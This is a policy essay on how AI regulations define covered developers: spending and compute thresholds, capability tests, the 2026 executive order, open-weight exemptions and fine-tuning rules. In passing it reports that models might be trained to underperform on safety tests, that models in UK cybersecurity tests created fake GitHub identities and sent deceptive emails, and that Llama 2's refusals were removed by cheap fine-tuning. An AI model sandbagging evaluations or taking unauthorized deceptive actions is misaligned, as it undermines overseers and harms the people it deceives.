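In a paper published on the same day as Anthropic's 2025 examples, Ball and Ramakrishnan make the main case for basing coverage on the company. They use the same $1 billion figure for research spending, but as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

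Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks come from how a company operates. A thief might steal the design of a powerful training method from a developer with poor security. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the developer's models. Two models might be dangerous together though neither is dangerous alone, for example if one can act on its own and the other knows a lot about biological weapons. None of these risks can be identified from the amount of compute used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

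This is a good argument for duties that apply to the whole company but a weaker one for using company size to decide who is covered, because a law can use a compute cutoff to select developers and then regulate their security and internal governance, as SB 53 partly does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would have many of the benefits they describe and call it a possible intermediate step.

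Their better argument for a spending test is stability. The group of frontier companies, which they put at five to ten in the United States, changes more slowly than training methods do. A spending threshold would therefore need updating less often than a compute cutoff, and legislators without technical training could follow the changes more easily. A spending test also avoids disputes over whether synthetic data or failed runs count toward a model's compute. It raises accounting disputes instead, but regulators have far more experience with those.

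The California report takes nearly the opposite view. In a passage that the business groups quoted to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it calls general developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable." It warns that they may miss small developers with influential and risky models, such as DeepSeek, and may catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

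A compute cutoff already prevents most cases of the second error, and counting only AI revenue and AI research spending prevents more. The report warns specifically about customary measures that ignore how the AI industry works, so Anthropic's 2026 rule partly addresses that warning, more fully than SB 53's test of total revenue does.

Neither rule fixes the first error. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, pre-training V3 cost about $5.3 million, less than a hundredth of Anthropic's spending threshold. DeepSeek's full research budget was certainly larger, but the example shows how little a developer may need to spend on the training run itself. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, or more so.

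How much this error matters depends on the law's purpose. The California report recommends matching the threshold to the law's aim, and accepts that revenue or headcount may be appropriate for protecting startups. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want the public and the government to learn about the most advanced systems, so it makes sense to start with the companies that spend the most. But if a law is meant to prevent the release of any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a revenue or spending test will exempt some of the developers the law most needs to cover.

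Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, company-based regulation would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining developers.

Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the errors. Technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches needlessly. A law could also set several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, and cover any company that meets at least one. This could cover a small developer with a dangerous model, because low revenue alone would no longer exempt it.

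## Capability triggers

A small developer with a dangerous model can fall below both financial and compute thresholds. A capability trigger would cover that developer because it depends on what the model can do. To write one, legislators or regulators have to name a dangerous ability, choose a test for it, set the score that triggers coverage, and decide who runs the test and when.

### Designing the test

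Suppose regulators worry about models that can break into computers. They could build a test from 100 programs with known security flaws, each running on an isolated machine, and count how many machines a model takes over. A rule could then cover any model that takes over at least 50 machines when a government laboratory tests it a month before release.

That sounds precise, but it leaves out how many attempts the model gets. Take a model with a 20% chance of breaking into each program on any one attempt. With one attempt per program, it should score about 20. With ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once on a given program is

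1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

so it should score about 89. The higher score may be the better guide to danger, since a real attacker can usually try again. Time limits, software tools and the testers' skill can also change the score a lot.

Luck can decide whether a model near the passing score passes. If all the tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds 45% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing a 100-task test that requires 50 successes. With 400 tasks and a passing score of 200, the chance falls to about 2.5%, but the test takes four times as long to run.

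Developers know their models best, but a developer that wants to avoid coverage has a reason to aim for a low score. A reader commenting on thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* worried that labs might train models to underperform on tests that could stop a release. Government testing wouldn't necessarily solve this, because such a model could underperform on the government's tests too.

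Testing can also be hazardous. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorized actions that two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safety filters. It said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. Still, a ten-person startup probably shouldn't run similar tests alone if experienced government testers had this much trouble.

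Timing is also a difficulty, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. If the test happens just before release, the developer may already have been using the model internally for months, and a model it never releases might never be tested.

### Testing to find out who needs testing

A capability trigger is circular because it is supposed to exempt developers whose models lack a dangerous ability, but someone has to test a model to learn whether it has that ability. If testing is one of the main costs of regulation, a startup could bear much of that cost just to establish that it is exempt. Regulators could let developers judge for themselves, but a developer that never tested its model could honestly say it had no evidence of danger.

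The practical answer is to select models for the full test with an easier-to-apply first filter, and compute is the obvious candidate. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that developers will release about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, including about 17 above 10^26. If the government reviewed each one for 30 days, it would have an average of about 2.6 reviews under way with the lower cutoff and 1.4 with the higher one. One well-staffed office could handle either workload, although reviews of updated versions would add to it.

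A compute filter would still miss efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1. Regulators could add a short public benchmark with a deliberately low passing score, and require the full test for any model that exceeds the compute cutoff or passes the benchmark. This would cost little per model. Developers could see the questions and train their models to fail them, though a model that did badly on general tests would also be harder to sell.

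The EU's rule already resembles this two-stage design, since officials can use evidence of a model's capabilities to exempt a model above the compute cutoff or cover one below it. A capability trigger therefore usually supplements a compute cutoff, even when companies present the two as alternatives.

### From "significant capability" to "most capable"

Companies have used capability language for years without defining it precisely. In 2023 OpenAI proposed that developers of models below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of licences and audits. Microsoft's policy blueprint of the same year singled out "highly capable" foundation models. A developer couldn't use either phrase to work out whether a rule covered its model.

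OpenAI returned to the subject in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for a federal law that would give a central role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Its coverage language varies with the duty:

- Yearly independent audits would apply to "large frontier developers", a term that the state laws define.
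- CAISI evaluations before public release would apply to "the most capable frontier models".
- Periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations would apply to frontier developers "above specified capability thresholds".

OpenAI gives no number for any of these groups, but it wants federal law to build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which use thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. Congress could copy those figures for audits and then use capability tests to choose which of the covered models need a CAISI evaluation. Models below the compute cutoff would then not need testing.

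The blueprint doesn't commit to that reading, because "most capable" could also describe a ranking in which CAISI evaluates the best few models regardless of how much compute they took. A model trained with 7 × 10^24 operations that matched the leaders would escape evaluation under the first reading but not the second. A ranking would always give CAISI a few models to evaluate, even if none was dangerous, and a model behind the leaders could later reach a dangerous level without being covered. If CAISI used a fixed score instead, the number of covered models would grow as more models reached it.

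Anthropic's framework of the same month starts with numerical thresholds and leaves open the possibility of a capability threshold later. This difference may be partly because uncertainty about who is covered is more worrying when the government can stop a release, though neither company gives this reason. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. OpenAI's evaluators could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

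### Whether startups can tell where they stand

OpenAI wrote that a federal framework should avoid "unnecessary barriers for startups". In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on the blueprint, Khan (2026) responded that OpenAI had asserted this protection without designing a way to provide it. The audits and evaluations would be a barrier for a startup entering the frontier tier. Khan argued that whether they protect new companies or established ones depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, neither of which OpenAI specified.

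This criticism is strongest for the CAISI evaluations and the periodic assessments. A startup with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model and $40 million in revenue can tell from the state laws that it would not have the duties of a large frontier developer. To predict whether its next model would need a federal evaluation under OpenAI's blueprint, it would have to guess how CAISI will measure ability, and possibly how good its rivals' models will be by then.

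A startup might also lose customers by being below the threshold. OpenAI wants federal agencies to prohibit the use of "frontier AI systems" that haven't undergone a recognized safety evaluation. If a startup's model counted as a frontier system but not as one of the most capable, the law wouldn't require an evaluation, but the startup would need one to sell the model to federal agencies. Whether it could get one would depend on CAISI's capacity or on the price private assessors charged.

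### Leaving the details to a technical agency

There is a good case for letting an agency fill in the missing parts. Tests become useless when every new model gets nearly full marks, and some questions about biological weapons are too dangerous to publish in a statute. For some abilities, Congress couldn't choose a sensible passing score today. OpenAI wants assessments of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI, but concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards it. It proposes that CAISI build its expertise first and take on new responsibilities gradually.

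Khan agrees that institutions should be adaptive but warns that an adaptive agency also has discretion, which leaves it open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. In OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would write the methods in collaboration with frontier developers and rely partly on measurements that the developers supply. Khan wants published methods, independent validation and final authorship by the agency. To issue binding rules, the agency would also have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law that requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and justify changes.

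Those safeguards need to cover the test procedure as well as the passing score. In the earlier hacking example, an agency could leave the official passing score at 50 but increase the number of attempts from one to ten. The model that had scored 20 would now score 89, and its developer would be subject to the rule. By contrast, everyone can see when an agency lowers a compute cutoff from 10^26 to 10^25.

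Definitions can also take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no agreed definition of an incident that companies must report. If Congress overrode the state laws while CAISI was still working out its thresholds, developers would lose a rule they could apply before they had a usable replacement. OpenAI proposes preemption with the federal framework already "in place", which would avoid this gap if Congress waited until the tests worked.

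Khan also questions whether OpenAI's network of private assessors is necessary, since there are only about five frontier labs and the government could assess them itself. The forecasts above support this for now. Even 32 reviews a year would be a modest workload, and expert staff would be the scarce resource, because running a finished model takes little computing power compared with training one.

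### The executive order's "covered frontier model"

Federal agencies have already tried to define coverage by ability. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave them 60 days to develop a classified process for testing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

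Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

The order left the definition itself for later, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, added that the order also doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" and apparently leaves the classified process to determine the meaning. This makes the circularity worse, because a developer facing an ordinary capability trigger can at least run the official test itself. Under the order, it has neither the test nor the score, so it can find out whether its model is covered only by approaching the government,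 as hightechir observes in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

The agencies finished their framework by the August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed on the framework, reports that it defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities, and poses a risk to national security. Axios' sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined, and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

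| Decision | OpenAI's blueprint | Executive order, and framework as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, recursive self-improvement | "Advanced cyber capabilities" in the order; "national security risks" in the framework |
| Test | CAISI to develop it | Classified |
| Passing score | None given | Not public |
| Who tests or decides | CAISI, or assessors it certifies | NSA director decides on coverage; officials from several agencies review models |
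| When | Before public release, and periodically | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |

If a model must meet all three conditions in the reported definition, the framework might not cover a specialized biology model that poses a serious national security risk but isn't state-of-the-art in general. The requirement to be state-of-the-art also makes coverage depend on other companies' progress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* offers its own definition of frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" today's most advanced models, and calls this a moving benchmark. Under a strict version of such a benchmark, a model that would be covered if finished in June might escape if finished in December, after a rival released something better, even though it would be just as capable of attacking a hospital's computers.

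According to Axios, many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. That may reassure startups, but they have no published threshold to check it against.

#### The companies consulted

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on a draft of the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta hadn't seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on August 4. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Nolan reports that Nvidia was also at the briefing, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the framework that day.

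None of these reports describes what any company asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether a company argued for a higher threshold, a different test or the exclusion of open models. By contrast, anyone could read Meta's response to NTIA's 2024 request for comments on open models and compare it with Meta's interests.

This process is also the best evidence of Google's current position on coverage. Nolan reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, so Google apparently accepts a voluntary rule based on capability. The agreement doesn't show what threshold Google would want in a binding law, or whether it would prefer one based on compute. It is also a weak commitment, since a company can later decline to submit a model.

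#### Coverage before there was a definition

Declining may be harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank highly critical of Trump, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, and this removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center calls this a de facto licensing system. Whether or not that label fits, officials were restricting particular models before the August deadline for deciding which models the order covered.

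The choice of agency may affect whether testing leads to mandatory permits. Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, welcomed OpenAI's plan because CAISI is a civilian agency that could do most of its testing without classification. He argued that a classified process was more likely to turn into mandatory permits. In remarks carried by Nolan's newsletter, Representative Trahan similarly said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

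Secrecy is easier to justify for the test questions than for the coverage rule. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a compute or capability screen that developers could use to check whether they face review. A startup well below the frontier could then rule itself out without contacting the NSA. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration hadn't published its framework as of October 13, and it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

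## Open-weight models and developers who modify them

If reports of the White House framework are right, it applies only to closed-source models, so a developer could avoid its voluntary review by publishing the model's weights. No enacted American law excludes all open-weight models. Companies have asked for open-weight exemptions for years, but an "exemption" can involve several separate issues. Legislators have to decide whether a law covers the company that trained and published the model, and whether it covers someone who downloads the model and trains it further. Some duties, such as shutting a model down, may also be impossible to carry out after publication, no matter who is responsible. A startup that builds on open models mostly wants to know whether its own changes will bring it under the law.

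### Treating open and closed models alike

Anthropic's June 2026 framework doesn't mention open-weight models. Its coverage rule depends on training compute, AI revenue and research spending, so the same criteria apply to companies that publish weights and companies that sell access. One of its optional safeguards against overreach would require the agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards. If adopted, that rule would make it hard for the agency to exempt open-weight models later.

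Even a threshold that covers open and closed developers equally could be harder on open developers. Under one of Anthropic's enforcement options, the agency could act if a model as deployed posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed developer can cite its filters that block dangerous requests. An open developer would have to show that the model is safe enough without such filters, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can switch them off.

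The possible remedies include a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer corrects the violation. A company that has published dangerous weights may be unable to do so, and the framework doesn't explain how the ban would then end.

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois share definitions that make no exception for open weights. The FRONTIER Act's definitions make none either, although its drafters clearly had open models in mind. The bill's U.S. House text defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy. It also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that sold access to a model in March and published the weights in September would therefore probably owe a second transparency report.

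Publishing a model's weights would reduce a developer's other duties under the bill. A large developer's framework has to describe cybersecurity only for nonpublic weights. Theft of weights is a reportable incident, but this requirement would have little practical effect for weights that anyone can download.

The 2025 federal bill that would have let the Energy Secretary propose new definitions was stricter. According to Biometric Update, it would have prohibited deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation program.

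### The EU's exemption

The EU AI Act has an open-source exemption. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't count, as BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes, so some open-weight models fall outside the exemption.

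The EU AI Act's open-source exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video. According to the guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, 10^23 FLOP is about what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The exemption therefore mainly helps developers of models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes many useful open models but few at the frontier.

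Within that range, the exemption removes the duty to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This seems sensible, because outsiders can study an open model directly but can't learn from the weights what text it was trained on.

### When a modifier becomes a developer

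Lawmakers have set a minimum size for the changes to a covered model that make someone a covered developer. Without a minimum, a hobbyist who fine-tuned a frontier model on a few thousand recipes could have to file the same reports as the laboratory that built it. But if changes never counted, a company could double the training of someone else's model without taking on any obligations.

The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. At the earlier estimate of $16 million per 10^25 operations, that much computing would have cost about $48 million, so the dollar test would have excluded almost nobody at first. It would have begun to matter once computing became nearly five times cheaper, which would take about four years at the recent rate of improvement in chips.

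The European Commission's guidelines use a proportion instead. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, the Act's term for a responsible developer, if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that if the modifier can't find out the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models.

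Suppose a startup downloads an open model with 400 billion active parameters, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of medical text:

6 × 400 billion × 10 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That costs about $40,000 and is more than a thousand times too small to reach either rule's threshold. The startup would need 12.5 trillion tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold and about 28 trillion to reach the EU's.

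Now suppose the startup raises enough money to spend about $64 million on 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how its position depends on the rule and on the model it started from.

| Original model | Startup's further training | SB 1047 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Not covered | Not a provider |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not a provider (threshold 6.7 × 10^25) |
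| Same model, but its developer keeps the compute secret | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Provider (threshold 3.3 × 10^24) |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Not covered | Provider (threshold 1.3 × 10^25) |

The two rules produce opposite results for the second and fourth rows. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered, so it did not cover even a very large modification of Llama 3.1 405B. The EU's proportional threshold rises with the size of the original model, so the startup can do more extra training on a larger model before the startup becomes a provider. A rising threshold is odd if the aim is to find dangerous models, because 4 × 10^25 operations of extra training could add at least as much danger to a frontier model as to a weaker one.

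The third row poses a different problem for startups. The threshold is twenty times lower because of the original developer's secrecy, and a startup can avoid this only by choosing another model.

A proportional threshold can also miss gradual changes. If four companies in turn each added training equal to 30% of the original compute, the total would more than double without any of them crossing the threshold.

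The one-third rule applies only to developers who modify someone else's model. When the original developer trains its model further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, however much compute the further training uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). An outside developer that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, so the startup wouldn't have to document the original training.

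#### The gap in the American definitions

California's SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifiers. The startup probably counts only its own operations, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. In that case, 4 × 10^25 is below the threshold. However, the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack count the original training run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read alone, that could mean that anyone who fine-tunes a model above 10^26 has made another model above 10^26.

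The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It copies California's method of counting but covers any entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the cutoff, without specifying whose computing power counts. The Under Secretary would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days. Those criteria determine when a change requires a new report, but they wouldn't necessarily settle who counts as the developer.

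Most startups would face at most the lighter set of duties under either law, because they earn too little for the heavier ones to apply. A software company with $2 billion in revenue could face the heavier duties. In California, fine-tuning one open model for $40,000 could make it a large frontier developer if the compute from the original training run counted toward its total.

Unlike these size thresholds, Dean Ball's draft statute treats anyone who fine-tunes a model's weights as the developer of the result. One of its provisions applies only to developers whose systems average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States. It counts people who start a session with the developer's own system or send it a request. People who run a downloaded copy do neither, so the developer of a very popular open model could have almost no users under this definition.

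### What companies with a stake asked for

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on August 2. At the time, it had investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers. The firm argued that the bill contained no protections for open-source models and created only an advisory committee that could recommend further rules for them.

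The firm's main argument about coverage was that SB 1047 would cover startups that modified open models. The bill defined "covered model derivatives" to include altered copies, with no minimum amount of computing for the alteration. The firm concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because defining an altered copy as a derivative doesn't make the person who altered it a developer. In the version that passed, fine-tuning made someone a developer only above the thresholds of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. The letter correctly said that the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar test at the time, but the legislature added the $10 million test later that month.

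The bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP applied to the extra computing someone used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The letter also warned that at least three existing models exceeded that figure and that the number of such models would probably triple within a year. But its examples, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4, exceeded it in their original training, so they didn't show how many startups would cross the threshold by fine-tuning.

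In November 2024 Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft, which sells access to both closed and open models, issued a joint statement asking lawmakers to focus on those who misuse AI and to avoid new barriers for startups. This would shift regulation away from developers in general, so neither company needed to propose a cutoff for open models.

Mistral, a French developer known for its open-weight models, took a similar position while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate the safety of AI products rather than the models underneath them. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models around the same time. The final Act does regulate the models, but it includes an exemption for smaller open ones. In February 2024, soon after negotiators reached agreement, Mistral released its most capable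 model without publishing the weights, so the exemption did not cover it.

Hugging Face wanted to protect people who share and modify models as well as those who train them. In 2023 it joined GitHub and several open-source groups in asking EU negotiators to ensure that posting AI components in a public repository wouldn't by itself bring developers under the AI Act. They also wanted lighter requirements for smaller foundation models. The repository exemption would suit Hugging Face, whose business is hosting other people's models, but it would also protect researchers who upload a model and earn nothing from it.

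IBM, which publishes its Granite models, has long asked governments to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and has opposed licences for developers. A rule based on uses would make a separate open-weight exemption mostly unnecessary, because training and publishing a model wouldn't trigger the main duties.

Meta took the clearest of the more recent positions in August 2026, when Zuckerberg asked for fewer hurdles for American open models, but he did not propose a threshold.

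Opponents of SB 1047 raised the issue of foreign competition in 2024. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted in a CalMatters story carried by Local News Matters that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models. They took the lead without American regulation, though regulation might have helped them do so sooner.

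### The case against an exemption

Meta itself told NTIA that it knew of no reliable way to regain control of published weights. This is a reason to require more testing before an open release than before a closed one.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this without removing the underlying knowledge. In 2023 the researchers Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B on a single chip for less than $200. The threshold in SB 1047's fine-tuning test was $10 million, about 50,000 times as much.

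Removing a model's safeguards is too small a change for any plausible modification threshold to cover. Thresholds based on compute are meant to cover modifiers who might have made a model much more capable, while removing safeguards only gives access to capabilities the model already has. A person who does this to plan an attack is also unlikely to file a transparency report, even if the law requires one. So a law meant to address this risk has to do so mainly through the original developer, before release.

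The version of SB 1047 quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB 1047 Amendments* required a developer's testing procedure to address the possibility that someone would use post-training modifications to create hazardous capabilities. An open developer could comply by training a test copy to drop its refusals and then measuring how much help it gives. The developer could also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for modifications to unlock.

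Meta's argument about marginal risk is a good reason to compare the results of such tests with what older tools and existing open models can do. It does little to justify exempting a developer from making that comparison, especially for a model more capable than any whose weights are already public. Exempting models well behind the frontier would add little risk, since people can already download more capable ones.

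### Shutting down a model that anyone can copy

Some duties are unworkable for open models even if everyone agrees on who should carry them out. Wiener said SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to models within the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this, pointing out that the August 2024 text included that limit only for derivatives, not for the covered model itself. On that reading, a developer that published its weights would have been responsible for shutting down every copy in the world. The final bill limited the requirement to models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

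That change made the duty feasible but much less useful. After a dangerous open release, the developer would have had to shut down only its own copies, while everyone else's kept running.

The letter also objected that developers would need a shutdown capability before training, when they couldn't yet know whether the bill covered their model. This objection is less convincing, since developers plan the compute for a large run well in advance.

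The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have a similar limit. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's deployment of a model, which would stop the developer from distributing more copies or running the model for customers. Unless the order provided otherwise, the suspension would also cover versions that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and new models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs.

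But the bill separately lists whom an order binds: the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. A startup that downloaded the weights a year ago and has never dealt with the developer probably isn't on that list, so the order could apply to the startup's modified model without binding the startup. The wording resembles the federal rule on court injunctions, which reaches people who help someone evade an order but generally not strangers acting independently.

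### Chinese developers and American rules

A foreign developer can also be hard to regulate even when a law clearly covers it. California's definitions depend on compute and revenue, not on where the developer is. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce normally means commerce between the United States and other countries. A laboratory in Hangzhou that sells access to American customers would very likely be covered.

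A laboratory that only posts free weights on an American website is a harder case. The bill doesn't require payment, and its definition of a foundation model includes models that people merely use in American commerce, but a court would have to decide whether posting a file counts as operating in that commerce.

States have less power to regulate developers outside their borders. Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 1047 didn't require developers to do business in California or have any other connection to the state. It argued that courts presume state laws don't apply outside the state, and that a state law may also be unconstitutional if it burdens commerce between states far more than it benefits the state. A Chinese laboratory with no office or customers in California could invoke that presumption at least as easily as a developer in Texas.

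If the federal bill covered the laboratory, and the laboratory met the financial tests for a large developer, it would have to register, pay a fee and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the maximum penalty for violating an emergency order is $10 million per violation per day. These requirements and penalties would be little threat to a company with no American assets or customers, but a much greater threat to one that rents computers in the United States, sells through American cloud platforms or hopes to list its shares in the United States.

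American regulators can reach the companies that host or adapt a Chinese laboratory's model more easily than the laboratory itself, but current rules seldom make those companies responsible. A firm that only hosts or deploys someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under New York's law, and the FRONTIER Act's definition also depends on training. A cloud platform with a contract to sell the laboratory's model might have to obey an emergency order because it is acting in concert with the laboratory, but it would not have to write the laboratory's transparency report.

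Congress could add a duty for hosts. For example, before offering a model above 10^26 FLOP to customers, a host might have to check that the developer has filed its disclosures. The number of models would be manageable, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above that cutoff by the end of 2026. But a host would often have to rely on outside estimates of compute, and users could still download the weights from a site in another country. The duty would also raise costs for startups that rent Chinese models for their low prices.

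An American company that adapts the model could become responsible if its own training passed the cutoff, or even after a small fine-tune if courts counted the original training run toward the company's total. The company would then have to report on a model whose training data and methods it might know little about. It could test the model for dangerous abilities, but it couldn't describe precautions that only the Chinese laboratory could have taken.

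Under EU rules, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market, unless the open-source exemption applies. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU as the model's provider. This gives European regulators a company to hold responsible, but that company may be very small. A US version of this rule with no revenue test could make a two-person startup responsible for a frontier model because it had built a chatbot on it.

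## Which firms each proposal would cover

When Anthropic published its June 2026 rule, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* named five companies the rule would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially" Meta. The available figures support all five, including Meta, and suggest that the rule would also cover ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It is unclear whether it would cover several other developers, mostly because outsiders don't know how much computation went into their largest models.

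### The figures

Most revenue figures for private AI companies are annualized, meaning a recent month's revenue is multiplied by twelve. The Chinese news article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张) reports Epoch AI's estimates for September 2026. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives estimates from Rhodium Group, an American research firm. The two sets agree on most companies, but Rhodium estimates DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million and Epoch AI at about twice that. For Alibaba and ByteDance, the figures mainly count what customers pay to use models over the internet, so their total AI revenue is higher.

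Research spending is harder to find, because companies seldom separate it from the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but that total includes more than research. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 208 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in the first half of 2026. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October.

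The compute column below gives the largest training run with a public numerical estimate. Most of these estimates date from June 2025 or earlier, so they are better read as minimums.

| Developer | Largest estimated training run (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | $65 billion annualized (张, September 2026) | Part of nearly $10 billion a quarter for computing (Epoch AI, third quarter of 2026) |
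| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI, June 2025) | $40 billion annualized (张, September 2026) | No separate figure |
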